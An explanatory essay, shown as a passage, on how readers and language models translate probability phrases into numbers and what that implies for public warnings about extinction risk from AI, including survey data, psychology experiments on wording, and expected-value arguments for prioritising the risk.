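Yet as a group the respondents ranked the phrases very consistently. The ranking from the pairwise choices and the ranking from the median numbers correlated at 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect match. Writers can rely on readers to know that "unlikely" is weaker than "could happen", but not to notice a distinction between "could" and "might", even if the writer chose the word carefully.

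### Who took the quiz

The respondents chose to take part, and people who volunteer for a quiz about probability words are probably more comfortable with percentages than the general public. About two-thirds of the respondents said they lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Of those who answered the question about their first language, 84% said it was English. Thimons describes the group as highly educated.

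*How likely is likely?* reports that when the polling company YouGov asked Britons to rate 16 likelihood words, "likely" scored an average of 6.65 out of 10. Its average in Kucharski's quiz was 72.6%. The quiz was taken by volunteers, which may explain some of the six-point gap, but so may the different scale. The gap is also small compared with the disagreement among the volunteers.

The missing context is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to AI. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. Human extinction has never happened, which should lower the number readers attach to a phrase, but its severity should raise it. The CAPphrase results don't show which effect is stronger. The order of the phrases and the wide disagreement about "could"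 are likely to carry over to statements about extinction from AI, but the 40% average may well not.

### Twenty earlier studies

CAPphrase is unusually large, but researchers had been collecting such numbers for decades. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study, even though the instructions and the form of the question differed. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were steady enough that official definitions might be based on them.

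Individual readers can disagree widely about a phrase even when the average is steady. If Kucharski repeated his quiz with another 5,000 similar people, the mean for "realistic possibility" would probably be near 57% again, and a tenth of them would again say 25% or less. Someone drafting a public statement can therefore predict the average reader's interpretation fairly well, but would often be wrong about a particular reader's.

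Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding a word such as "very" moves a phrase's meaning halfway to the end of the scale. CAPphrase fits this rule well, if "highly" works like "very". Its respondents put "likely" at 72.6% on average, so "highly likely" should be at 86.3%, halfway to 100%. The actual mean was 85.3%. "Unlikely" was at 19%, so "highly unlikely" should be at 9.5%, and the actual mean was 9.2%. A writer who adds "highly" to "unlikely" can therefore expect to halve the average reading. Someone who believes that the risk of extinction is one in a thousand would need a much stronger phrase.

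In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report that only "possible", of the 52 expressions, had distinctly different meanings for different people, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%. The human average was about 37%, though few of those people may have had that figure in mind. The people near zero seem to have taken "possible" literally, as "not impossible". The others may have taken it to mean that the event could easily go either way. If a scientist says that extinction from AI is possible, some readers will therefore understand only that nobody can rule it out, while others will think it is about as likely as not.

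### Phrases from AI warnings that lack measurements

Most of the phrases with good data are everyday ones, such as "could happen", "unlikely", "highly unlikely" and "remote chance". These all have close equivalents in statements about AI. For "serious possibility", there are at least the figures that Sherman Kent's colleagues gave him in 1951, which ranged from 20% to 80%.

No published study appears to have asked people to translate "non-trivial chance", "non-negligible", "meaningful risk" or Hassabis's "non-zero" into numbers. None of these is among the 19 phrases in CAPphrase, and neither is "serious risk". The figures for "serious possibility" are a poor substitute because "serious" is ambiguous in "serious risk".

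Mosteller and Youtz's rule can't supply a number for "non-trivial" either. The rule adjusts the average for a phrase such as "likely", but "non-trivial" rests on a judgement about what is too small to matter. Because that judgement depends on the subject, a number measured without a context would be of little use.

A translation task would also not show whether readers infer an upper limit from these phrases. Membership functions could, but the series of probabilities would have to go down to 0.1% or lower. The question would also have to name the event, since "a non-trivial chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" may have a different curve from "a non-trivial chance" alone. Until someone runs such a study, claims about how the public interprets "non-trivial" are guesses, including the common-sense claim that it sounds small.

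### AI researchers and the general public

Axios, reporting on the September 2026 exchange, described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. This is a journalist's observation, and no experiment seems to have compared the numbers that AI researchers and members of the public attach to the same phrases.

Researchers and the public might attach different numbers to the same phrase, so that a researcher says "a small chance" to mean 10% and the public takes it to mean 2%. Or they might agree on the number but react to it differently, as in Axios' comparison with an aircraft maker's head of safety, where the passengers understand 10% and find it intolerable.

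A translation task can detect only the first kind of difference. If the second kind is the main one, agreeing on what the words mean would not bring the groups much closer. AI researchers, whose own estimates of the risk vary enormously, may also differ among themselves, but nobody appears to have measured those differences either.

### Specialists and officials

The evidence is mixed on whether specialists in general attach different numbers to a phrase than other people do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites 2025 research by Jackson and colleagues as documenting "substantial vocabulary mismatches" between expert panels and the public. But Mosteller and Youtz found similar averages among students, doctors and science writers.

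Both findings could be right, since sitting on a panel that has agreed on its own definitions could change what a person understands by "likely" even if having a technical job does not. For example, analysts who follow the British definition use "realistic possibility" for 40–50%, but a member of the public who has never seen the definition could take it to mean 80%. AI researchers have no such agreed definitions, which would make them more like the doctors. Specialists are also not necessarily good with probabilities. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that clinicians often lack formal training in statistics and struggle to interpret estimates of risk.

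Officials who read and write assessments also attach different numbers to the same phrase. In a report on whether the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia, Kent used "serious possibility" to mean about 65%, but the chairman of an important committee told him that he had taken it to mean a much lower number. Kent then found that the colleagues who wrote such reports with him also had very different numbers in mind.

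Kent later had about two dozen NATO officers, accustomed to reading intelligence reports, translate phrases into numbers. They agreed on some phrases and were far apart on others, according to Mauboussin and Mauboussin. So a minister with long experience of intelligence reports may still take a "serious possibility" of extinction to mean 20% or 80%. These are small studies of Cold War officials, but nothing in the larger surveys suggests that such disagreement has disappeared.

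### People with low numeracy

Ulmer and colleagues warn that listeners with low numeracy, meaning those who are less able to work with numbers, may misinterpret percentages. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a trade-off. Words are easier for such readers to grasp intuitively, but different people understand the same words differently. Using a number therefore removes one source of confusion but doesn't guarantee that everyone receives the same message.

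Low numeracy also makes the measurements harder to trust. If a person isn't sure how 5% differs from 0.5%, the number they type for "remote chance" is weak evidence of how they understand the phrase. CAPphrase recorded education but not numeracy. Pairwise comparisons would be a better way to study these readers, though they would show only how readers rank the phrases.

### Other countries and languages

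Differences between countries are small in CAPphrase. After allowing for age, education and language, Kucharski found that Americans gave figures about 1.03 times as high as Britons did for the same phrase. If a typical Briton puts "could happen" at 40%, a comparable American would put it at about 41%. People aged 55–64 gave figures about 0.97 times as high as those aged 35–44, and people with more degrees gave answers that were lower by only a few percent.

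With more than 5,000 respondents, even a difference this small can be statistically significant, and Kucharski questions whether it matters in practice. The difference is trivial compared with the spread of answers for "could happen", where the middle 80% run from 15% to 60%. A warning doesn't need separate British and American versions.

Mauboussin and Mauboussin likewise saw no meaningful differences by age, but they found that women gave higher numbers than men for vague expressions such as "maybe", "possibly" and "might happen". CAPphrase had no question about gender, so its data can't be used to check this.

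Fluency in English seems to have a small effect on the numbers people attach to a phrase. *How Likely is 'Likely'?* (Hardin, 2026) found in the CAPphrase data that respondents who said they were not fluent gave slightly higher averages for low-probability phrases and slightly lower averages for high-probability ones, but there were only 40 of them, so this is weak evidence. Mauboussin and Mauboussin found just one phrase that native and non-native speakers read differently, the American sporting idiom "slam dunk", which native speakers put at 93% on average and non-native speakers at 81%. A writer with an international audience should worry more about idioms than about words like "likely".

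All of these people were reading English. A Chinese newspaper reporting an American warning has to choose a Chinese phrase, and the similarity between British and American readers is no evidence that this phrase will suggest the same number. Mosteller and Youtz described the effects of translation in earlier studies as mild. An experiment on the IPCC's terms in 24 countries provides much broader evidence, though it concerns climate reports.

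### Language models as readers

People increasingly use chatbots to summarise reports or explain statements, so the numbers that language models attach to probability phrases matter too. In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times per expression for a number from 0 to 100, and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

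The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people do to the expressions in between. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. The gap was perhaps two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", though Petridis and colleagues regard this result as only suggestive.

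The human averages are more than 35 years old, and readers may have changed since. CAPphrase allows a partial check. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their averages would add up to 100. The sum is 85 in the older human studies, about 96 for the models and 91.6 in CAPphrase, so Kucharski's respondents are closer to the models than to the earlier participants on this pair. But for "probable" and "improbable", the sum is 84 in the older studies, 91 for the models and 85 in CAPphrase. The age of the older studies could therefore explain some of the difference between people and models on the first pair, but hardly any on the second.

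When a chatbot and its user attach different numbers to a word, the direction of the error depends on whether the chatbot is interpreting the word or using it. Suppose that a model associates "unlikely" with 25% and its user associates it with 19%. If the user asks what probability a scientist meant by "unlikely", the model will answer 25%, and the risk will seem larger than the user would have guessed. If the model describes its own estimate of 25% as "unlikely", the user will take it to mean 19%, and the risk will seem smaller than the model estimated.

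A model's own view of the subject can also affect the number it attaches to a phrase. In an experiment by Belem and colleagues, described by Petridis and colleagues, models gave a phrase a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true than one they treated as false. People do this too, but much less. A model trained to treat extinction from AI as plausible might therefore give a higher number to Christiano's "meaningful risk" than a model trained to treat it as far-fetched. Nobody seems to have tested this on statements about AI.

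Some models are also inconsistent when they convert a number to a word and back. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. The small model Llama3-8B was off by 27.7 points, more than the roughly 25 points it would have been off by if it had always answered 50.

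In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how nine language models put probabilities into words. They gave the models samples from simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and seeing the northern lights, and had them choose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same term when they saw the same forecast again, but they sometimes used a weaker term for a higher probability. They were even worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. Most of the nine were small, so the models behind popular chatbots may do better, although GPT-5.4 was among those tested.

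A model that has trouble with uncertainty could misreport a statement such as Hinton's, which gave a figure of 10% but added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. A summary that kept the figure and garbled the caveat would make Hinton sound far surer than he was. Jackson and colleagues, whose work Cerda-Mardini and colleagues review, found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or when the user sounded anxious. Someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone may well sound anxious when asking about it.

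## How a grave outcome and the direction of the wording change the reading

Kucharski's respondents took "could happen" to mean a probability of about 40%, with no event specified. When people read a real warning, they know what the event is and adjust the number to how rare and how grave it is.

### Rare events

The *base rate* of an event is how common it normally is. Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003) gives the example of a "slight chance" of rain, which people take to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. This is sensible, since the phrase is vague and listeners interpret it using what they know about the weather.

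Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), found the same pattern among students and among professional weather forecasters, who judged medical situations. The effect was strong for neutral terms such as "possible" and for higher ones such as "usually".

Context can also change how people read percentages. In *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?* (1999), Windschitl and Weber told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Some believed the trip was to Calcutta, others to Honolulu. The Calcutta group described the same 30% in stronger words and later remembered the number as higher. Human extinction has never happened, so readers may feel that a 10% chance of it is smaller than a 10% chance of a flood.

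### Grave events

Weber and Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) showed that an event's severity, as well as its base rate, affects how people interpret such words. In one experiment, which Patt and Schrag describe, participants judged what probability a doctor meant by a phrase such as "slight chance" when talking about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. At first they gave lower probabilities for the more serious conditions, probably because people assume that serious illnesses are rarer.

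When participants then learned that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher numbers for more severe conditions. This is the *severity effect*, in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. But the numbers fell again for life-threatening conditions, so the effect may not keep growing for an outcome as severe as extinction. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained.

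Patt and Schrag got the opposite result from 152 science students at Boston University. Half of the students played a television weather forecaster and chose words to describe a 10% chance of either a hurricane hitting Boston or early snow flurries there. The other half heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. The forecasters tended to use stronger words for the hurricane, but the listeners most often chose 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

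Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the likelihood of grave events, and that listeners expect this and correct for it. If so, a researcher could call a 10% chance of extinction "likely" and some listeners would still infer roughly the right number.

However, the two events differed in severity and probably also in base rate. Students may have given the hurricane a lower number because they thought a hurricane in Boston was rarer than a September snow flurry, so the experiment doesn't establish which difference lowered the numbers.

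Harris and Corner solved this problem in *Communicating environmental risks* (2011) by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. Participants read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make an island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected the island. People took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear, although the rise was equally rare in both versions. The result is therefore a better guide to the effect of severity than the hurricane study.

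### Politeness as an explanation

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "You will possibly go deaf." The doctor may be unsure, or may be breaking bad news gently. A patient who suspects the doctor is being gentle will assume that the real probability is higher than "possibly" suggests. Bonnefon and Villejoubert argue in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) that this explains the severity effect, because people expect more tact when the news is worse.

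In one study, 810 adults in France imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or being tactful. The table shows the average of the best-fitting probabilities.

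| How participants understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

The share of people who took the doctor's wording as tact rose from 17.4% for insomnia to 60% for deafness. That rise accounts for nearly all of the gap between the average estimates, which were 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. In the deafness case, people who heard tact averaged 74% and the rest averaged 55%. If only 17.4% had heard tact, the overall average would have been about 58% (0.826 × 55% + 0.174 × 74%). The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave almost identical estimates, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

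This is good evidence, but participants answered the question about tact after giving their ratings. Some may have chosen "tactful" to justify a high rating.

Sirota and Juanchich (2012) found in the four experiments of *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* that people could also hear a figure such as "50%" or "1 chance in 3" as a softened version of the truth.

The explanation fits warnings about AI less well than it fits a conversation with a doctor, because a doctor is talking to one patient about that patient's body, while a researcher posting on X is addressing millions of people and has no particular person's feelings to spare. But speakers also soften statements to protect themselves, as Coxon suggests in remarking that senior people "couch their phrasing" to sound sensible. Readers who believe this have a reason to read Christiano's "meaningful risk" the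 way the patients read "possibly", and to assume that the private estimate is higher than the phrase implies.

### Do insiders soften their public wording?

Ordinary speakers sometimes choose probability words out of tact or caution when they give bad news. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that a newly bought second-hand car would break down or that some shares would lose value. Participants chose from seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were tact or caution in case the speaker turned out to be wrong.

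Tactful and cautious speakers understated the risk much more often than speakers who said they were simply giving the probability. In the car scenario, 51% of the tactful speakers, 42% of the cautious ones and 14% of the others chose a phrase that stood for less than 50%. In the investment scenario, the figures were 26%, 47% and 6%.

In the car scenario, another 42% of the cautious speakers erred in the other direction and chose a phrase that was too strong. Sirota and Juanchich suggest that some people worry about being blamed for exaggerating a danger, and others for playing one down. Only 24 speakers in that scenario were cautious, so the even split is a rough result.

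Either worry could affect someone who works on AI. An executive may fear sounding like a crank, and a safety researcher may fear having given too weak a warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports an accusation opposite to Coxon's, from critics who think OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate what their products can do, so that investors value the companies more highly and governments adopt rules that put smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

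Marks's comment that more senior employees are more concerned fits Coxon's account, but it doesn't show that they understate their concern in public. Showing that would require comparing what the same people say in public and in private, and no such comparison appears to have been published. A reader who trusts Coxon will therefore assume that an executive's phrase understates the executive's concern, while one who suspects hype will assume that it overstates it.

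### The less costly error

The other explanation is that underestimating the probability of a grave event usually does more damage than overestimating it, so people who are unsure what a phrase means may lean towards the higher number. Psychologists call this imbalance an asymmetric loss function, and in 1994 Elke Weber described how it affects judgements of uncertain events.

For example, a reader might think that "a small chance" could mean any value from 0% to 20%, all equally plausible. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad for each percentage point of error, the best single guess is the midpoint, 10%. If underestimating is three times as bad per point, the best guess rises to 15%, which has a three-in-four chance of being too high. If overestimating is three times as bad per point, the best guess falls to 5%.

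No error could be worse than failing to prevent extinction, but that gives readers a strong reason to favour the higher number only if their guess affects what somebody does. Most people who see a warning on their phone can do little about AI, whichever number they settle on. A legislator who is considering a ban can act, but has to weigh the risk of failing to prevent extinction against the risk of imposing a needless ban. Such a ban might delay new medicines, for instance, and a legislator who cares most about that could favour the lower number.

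Neither explanation fits all of the evidence. Politeness doesn't easily explain the island study, in which nobody was breaking bad news to the reader. The costly-error explanation doesn't easily explain why the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave both the same number. They considered deafness worse than insomnia, so they had more reason to avoid underestimating it. Perhaps tact matters more in private conversations, and the consequences of errors in public forecasts. Warnings about AI are closer to the island forecast than to the doctor's appointment, which slightly favours the costly-error explanation.

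### The combined effect on extinction

The island study isolates the effect of an outcome's severity, but someone who reads "a small chance of human extinction" also responds to the rarity of the event, which shifts the probability they infer in the opposite direction. Nobody can calculate the combined effect from the existing studies, because none used an event that was both unprecedented and fatal to everyone.

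Readers also start with very different beliefs. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If perceived base rates affect readings here as they do for rain, these voters will attach a higher number to "a small chance" than voters who find the idea absurd. An average for the whole public could hide two quite separate groups.

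A direct test could borrow the design of the island study. All participants would read the same sentence about people losing control of an AI system, containing the same likelihood phrase. Some would learn that the loss of control would kill everyone, and others that engineers could shut the system down within a day. This would measure the severity effect for AI. To measure the effect of rarity as well, the researchers would need to include a familiar event for comparison.

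### Directionality

*Directionality* is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening, as "a small chance" does, or to it not happening, as "unlikely" does. Teigen introduced the term in a conference talk in 1987. He and Wibecke Brun later devised a test in which people complete a sentence that contains the phrase and breaks off after "because". People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ..." with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand, but they complete "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ..." with reasons against one, such as new oil fields.

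The direction of a phrase is separate from the probability it conveys. Teigen told participants about two forecasters. One said it was possible that oil would reach $20, and the other said it was not quite certain. Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. When Teigen told another group that oil had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

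People who disagree widely about what probability a phrase expresses usually agree about its direction, meaning whether it draws attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. The direction influences what they do. For example, they will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain".

The choice of direction can also show what a speaker is arguing against. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people more often called a 30% probability "unlikely" after someone else had estimated 50%, but "a chance" after an estimate of 10%. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% might therefore tell Hubinger that it is unlikely, and tell the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, that there is a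 chance of it.

### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recommends the word "unlikely" for low probabilities. Juanchich and colleagues suspected that this word was undermining the IPCC's message, so they tested how the direction of the wording affects the way people read climate forecasts, in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants.

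In the second experiment, 481 British residents saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility" in four tasks. They gave the phrase a number, chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood, and picked a sea-level rise from a chart to fit the phrase. They also imagined a televised discussion in which a scientist used the phrase about a temperature rise of 3°C, and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others.

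| Response | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Chose a reason why the flood would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | 48% | 22% |
| Thought the scientist agreed with the others | 22% | 47% |
| Picked a sea-level rise outside the range of the models | 60% | 11% |

People read "unlikely" as a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", yet nearly everyone completed a sentence containing it with a reason why the flood would not happen. The last row shows the extremity effect again. This effect may help explain the perceived disagreement, because people who picked a value outside the range were also more likely to think that the scientist disagreed with colleagues.

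A phrase can draw attention to reasons an event might not happen without containing a negative word. In the first experiment, 86% of participants completed "the likelihood is low" with a reason the flood might not happen, almost as many as the 91% for "unlikely". The share was 43% for "a small probability" and 21% for "a small possibility", the most positive of the four phrases. Replacing "extinction is unlikely" with "the likelihood of extinction is low" therefore probably doesn't change the emphasis.

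The third experiment used newspaper headlines instead of a television debate, because a debate may encourage people to imagine disagreement. Its 414 participants estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast, and how much it was based on objective evidence. For a forecast of warming in Australia, "a small possibility" scored much higher than "unlikely" on both questions. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference in agreement was small and the difference in evidence was not statistically significant.

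### Concern and prior beliefs

The fifth experiment used an IPCC forecast. The 802 participants each read one of four versions of it, then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 4 about agreement, emphasis and their own concern about climate change.

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists out of 100 who would agree | Said it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
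| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The wording changed the first two answers a great deal. Juanchich and colleagues had expected concern to differ between the four groups, but it did not differ significantly. One participant said the negative wording could itself cause alarm because it seemed to deny how serious the matter was.

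In the sixth experiment they asked instead how far the statement *aimed* to raise concern and prompt action. This time "a small probability" scored higher than "unlikely". Readers may notice that one wording is meant to sound more worrying without becoming more worried themselves. Jain's poll also suggests that concern about AI is hard to shift. In that poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their two most important issues.

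The sixth experiment also showed that prior beliefs limit how much the wording affects perceived agreement and evidence. Its 873 participants read forecasts for Britain based on either low or high greenhouse gas emissions. The wording made a clear difference in the low-emission temperature forecast, which was below what people already expected. In the high-emission temperature forecast, it made no significant difference to perceived agreement or evidence. It made little difference to either in forecasts of winter rain.

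This suggests another interpretation of the results on agreement. Participants who already expected a lot of warming may have thought that "it is unlikely" was wrong and assumed that few scientists would endorse it, without inferring that scientists disagree with one another about the climate. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment after allowing for belief in climate change.

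The sixth experiment implies that, for AI, the choice between "unlikely" and "a small possibility" may matter least to people who consider extinction far-fetched, since almost any warning exceeds what they expect. The wording may matter more to voters who already think extinction likely.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases when scientific evidence supports a low probability, because these phrases signal agreement and good evidence. This is sound advice when scientists agree, but AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction have been as far apart as 0.1% and 25%, so a positive phrase could mislead readers into thinking there is a consensus.

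### Two sentences about the same 10%

Consider a researcher who puts the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10%. The researcher could truthfully write either of these sentences:

- "There is a small possibility that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."
- "It is unlikely that AI will cause human extinction by 2100."

If readers treat these two sentences as they treated the climate forecasts, they will read both as meaning around 15–25%, which is higher than the researcher means. The rarity and gravity of extinction could raise or lower that number, but there is no obvious reason why they would change it much more for one sentence than for the other.

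When readers ask themselves why the sentence is true, "a small possibility" should tend to make them think of causes, such as companies building systems they don't know how to control, while "unlikely" should tend to make them think of obstacles, such as governments stepping in first. Readers of "unlikely" are also more apt to imagine the researcher contradicting more worried colleagues, and to suppose that the evidence for extinction is thin.

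The result of the fifth experiment suggests that neither sentence would concern readers more than the other, but the wording might still affect their decisions. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate an area when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability", although the risk was the same. An official who reads that extinction is unlikely may likewise be slower to act, though this is a guess based on the landslide game.

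Replacing the phrase with "a 10% chance" wouldn't make the sentence neutral. The range 10–33% drew attention to the event at least as strongly as "a small probability" did, so "a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction" probably resembles the first sentence. "A 90% chance that AI will not cause human extinction" probably resembles the second. A writer who wants to favour neither direction could give both figures, though none of these experiments tested that wording.

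## What "should be a global priority" implies about probability

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", without using a term for likelihood such as "unlikely" or "a small possibility". People who sincerely sign it must believe something about the probability, but they need to believe very little. Whether a risk should be a priority also depends on how much is at stake, how far action would reduce the risk, and what else the same effort could achieve.

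### An inequality for priorities

Let *p* be the probability that AI causes human extinction if nobody makes an extra effort to prevent it, *N* the number of people who would die, and *r* the share of the risk that the effort would remove. Let *A* be the number of lives that the same money and work would save in their best alternative use. On a simple view, the effort deserves priority when

*p* × *r* × *N* > *A*

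The left side is the number of lives the effort would save on average. About eight billion people are alive, which gives these figures:

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives saved if effort removes 1% of the risk | Lives saved if effort removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 8 million | 80 million |

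Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is not predicting that eight million people will die, because in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

Suppose the best alternative is a vaccine programme that would save 500,000 lives. If the AI effort would remove 1% of the risk, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% should prefer the vaccines, while someone who puts it at 1% or 10% should prefer the AI effort. If it would remove 10% of the risk, all three should prefer the AI effort, so they could sign the same sentence even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of 100.

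A high probability of extinction isn't enough by itself to make reducing the risk a priority. Someone might put the probability at 10% but think that no effort could reduce it by more than one part in 100,000. That person would expect the effort to save at most 8,000 lives, and should fund the vaccines instead.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest probability at which the effort is worthwhile, *A* / (*r* × *N*). In the vaccine example, this is 0.625% if the effort removes 1% of the risk and 0.0625% if it removes 10%. A reader who doesn't know what a signatory thinks about *A* and *r* can't work out the minimum. The minimum is also lower if the signatory counts people who have not been born yet, and would be a hundred times lower if they expect extinction to prevent 99 future lives for every person now alive.

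### Timothy Gowers's calculation

In 2026 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers used this kind of reasoning about his decision to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, was setting up the institute and had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he was less concerned than Tsimerman and joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the work is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

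The 0.1% here is the reduction in risk, *p* × *r*, not the risk itself. It has to mean 0.1 percentage points, as in a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its size, to 9.99%, would save only 800,000 expected lives.

Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could accept Gowers's figure only by supposing that mathematicians can eliminate the risk. Someone who puts it at 30% would need to suppose only that they can remove one part in 300. Gowers mentions that people in some circles would not consider a 30% chance within five years an extreme estimate.

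The calculation assumes, without showing, that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. But Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he was giving up less than a mathematician with high hopes for that research would have. He could therefore reasonably make the move at a lower probability of success.

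### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for their wallet and promises a vast reward the next day. However unlikely the passer-by thinks the reward is, the stranger can promise one big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A critic could say that warnings about AI work the same way, with eight billion deaths in place of the reward.

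The comparison with Pascal's mugging is weak for most published estimates. The mugging relies on a reward with no upper limit and a probability far smaller than one in a thousand. The sceptical group that Lohn described gave an estimate of one in a thousand, and people routinely insure their homes against losses about that unlikely in a given year. The number of deaths also has a limit if only living people count.

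In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) argues for spending without relying on a minute probability or on concern for future generations. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones's fuller model supported spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considered.

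The objection has more force against small individual contributions. A donor cares about the chance that the donation prevents extinction, which might be one in a billion even if the risk of extinction is 10%. With eight billion people alive, that chance still amounts to eight lives saved in expectation. People accept a small chance of making a difference when they vote in a national election, but they know how votes decide the result. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a research grant affects the chance of extinction.

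Errors in the risk estimate carry over into the expected number of deaths. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.001% doesn't know whether expected deaths are eight million or 80,000. This uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, since the true figure could also be higher than the estimate. The effect of acting is even harder to judge, because *r* can be negative. For example, if careful developers paused and a reckless one took the lead, the pause could raise the risk, and the same multiplication would then give the number of additional expected deaths.

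The size of the stakes also can't settle a choice between two ways of preventing extinction, because eight billion lives are at stake in both. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% from AI and 0.5% from an engineered pandemic, and that the same budget would remove either 1% of the AI risk or 10% of the pandemic risk. Spending it on AI would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and spending it on the pandemic would lower it by 0.05. The money should therefore go to preventing the pandemic, even though the pandemic is half as likely to cause extinction.

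### "Alongside pandemics and nuclear war"

The 2023 statement puts AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A reader could take "alongside" to mean that extinction from AI is as likely as these other risks, as important, or only in the same category.

The least plausible reading of the statement is that the three risks it names are equally likely. It compares *extinction* from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in general, including those that most people would survive. The statement appeared more than three years into the Covid pandemic. This reading would imply that extinction from AI is about as likely as another pandemic, which few signatories can have believed.

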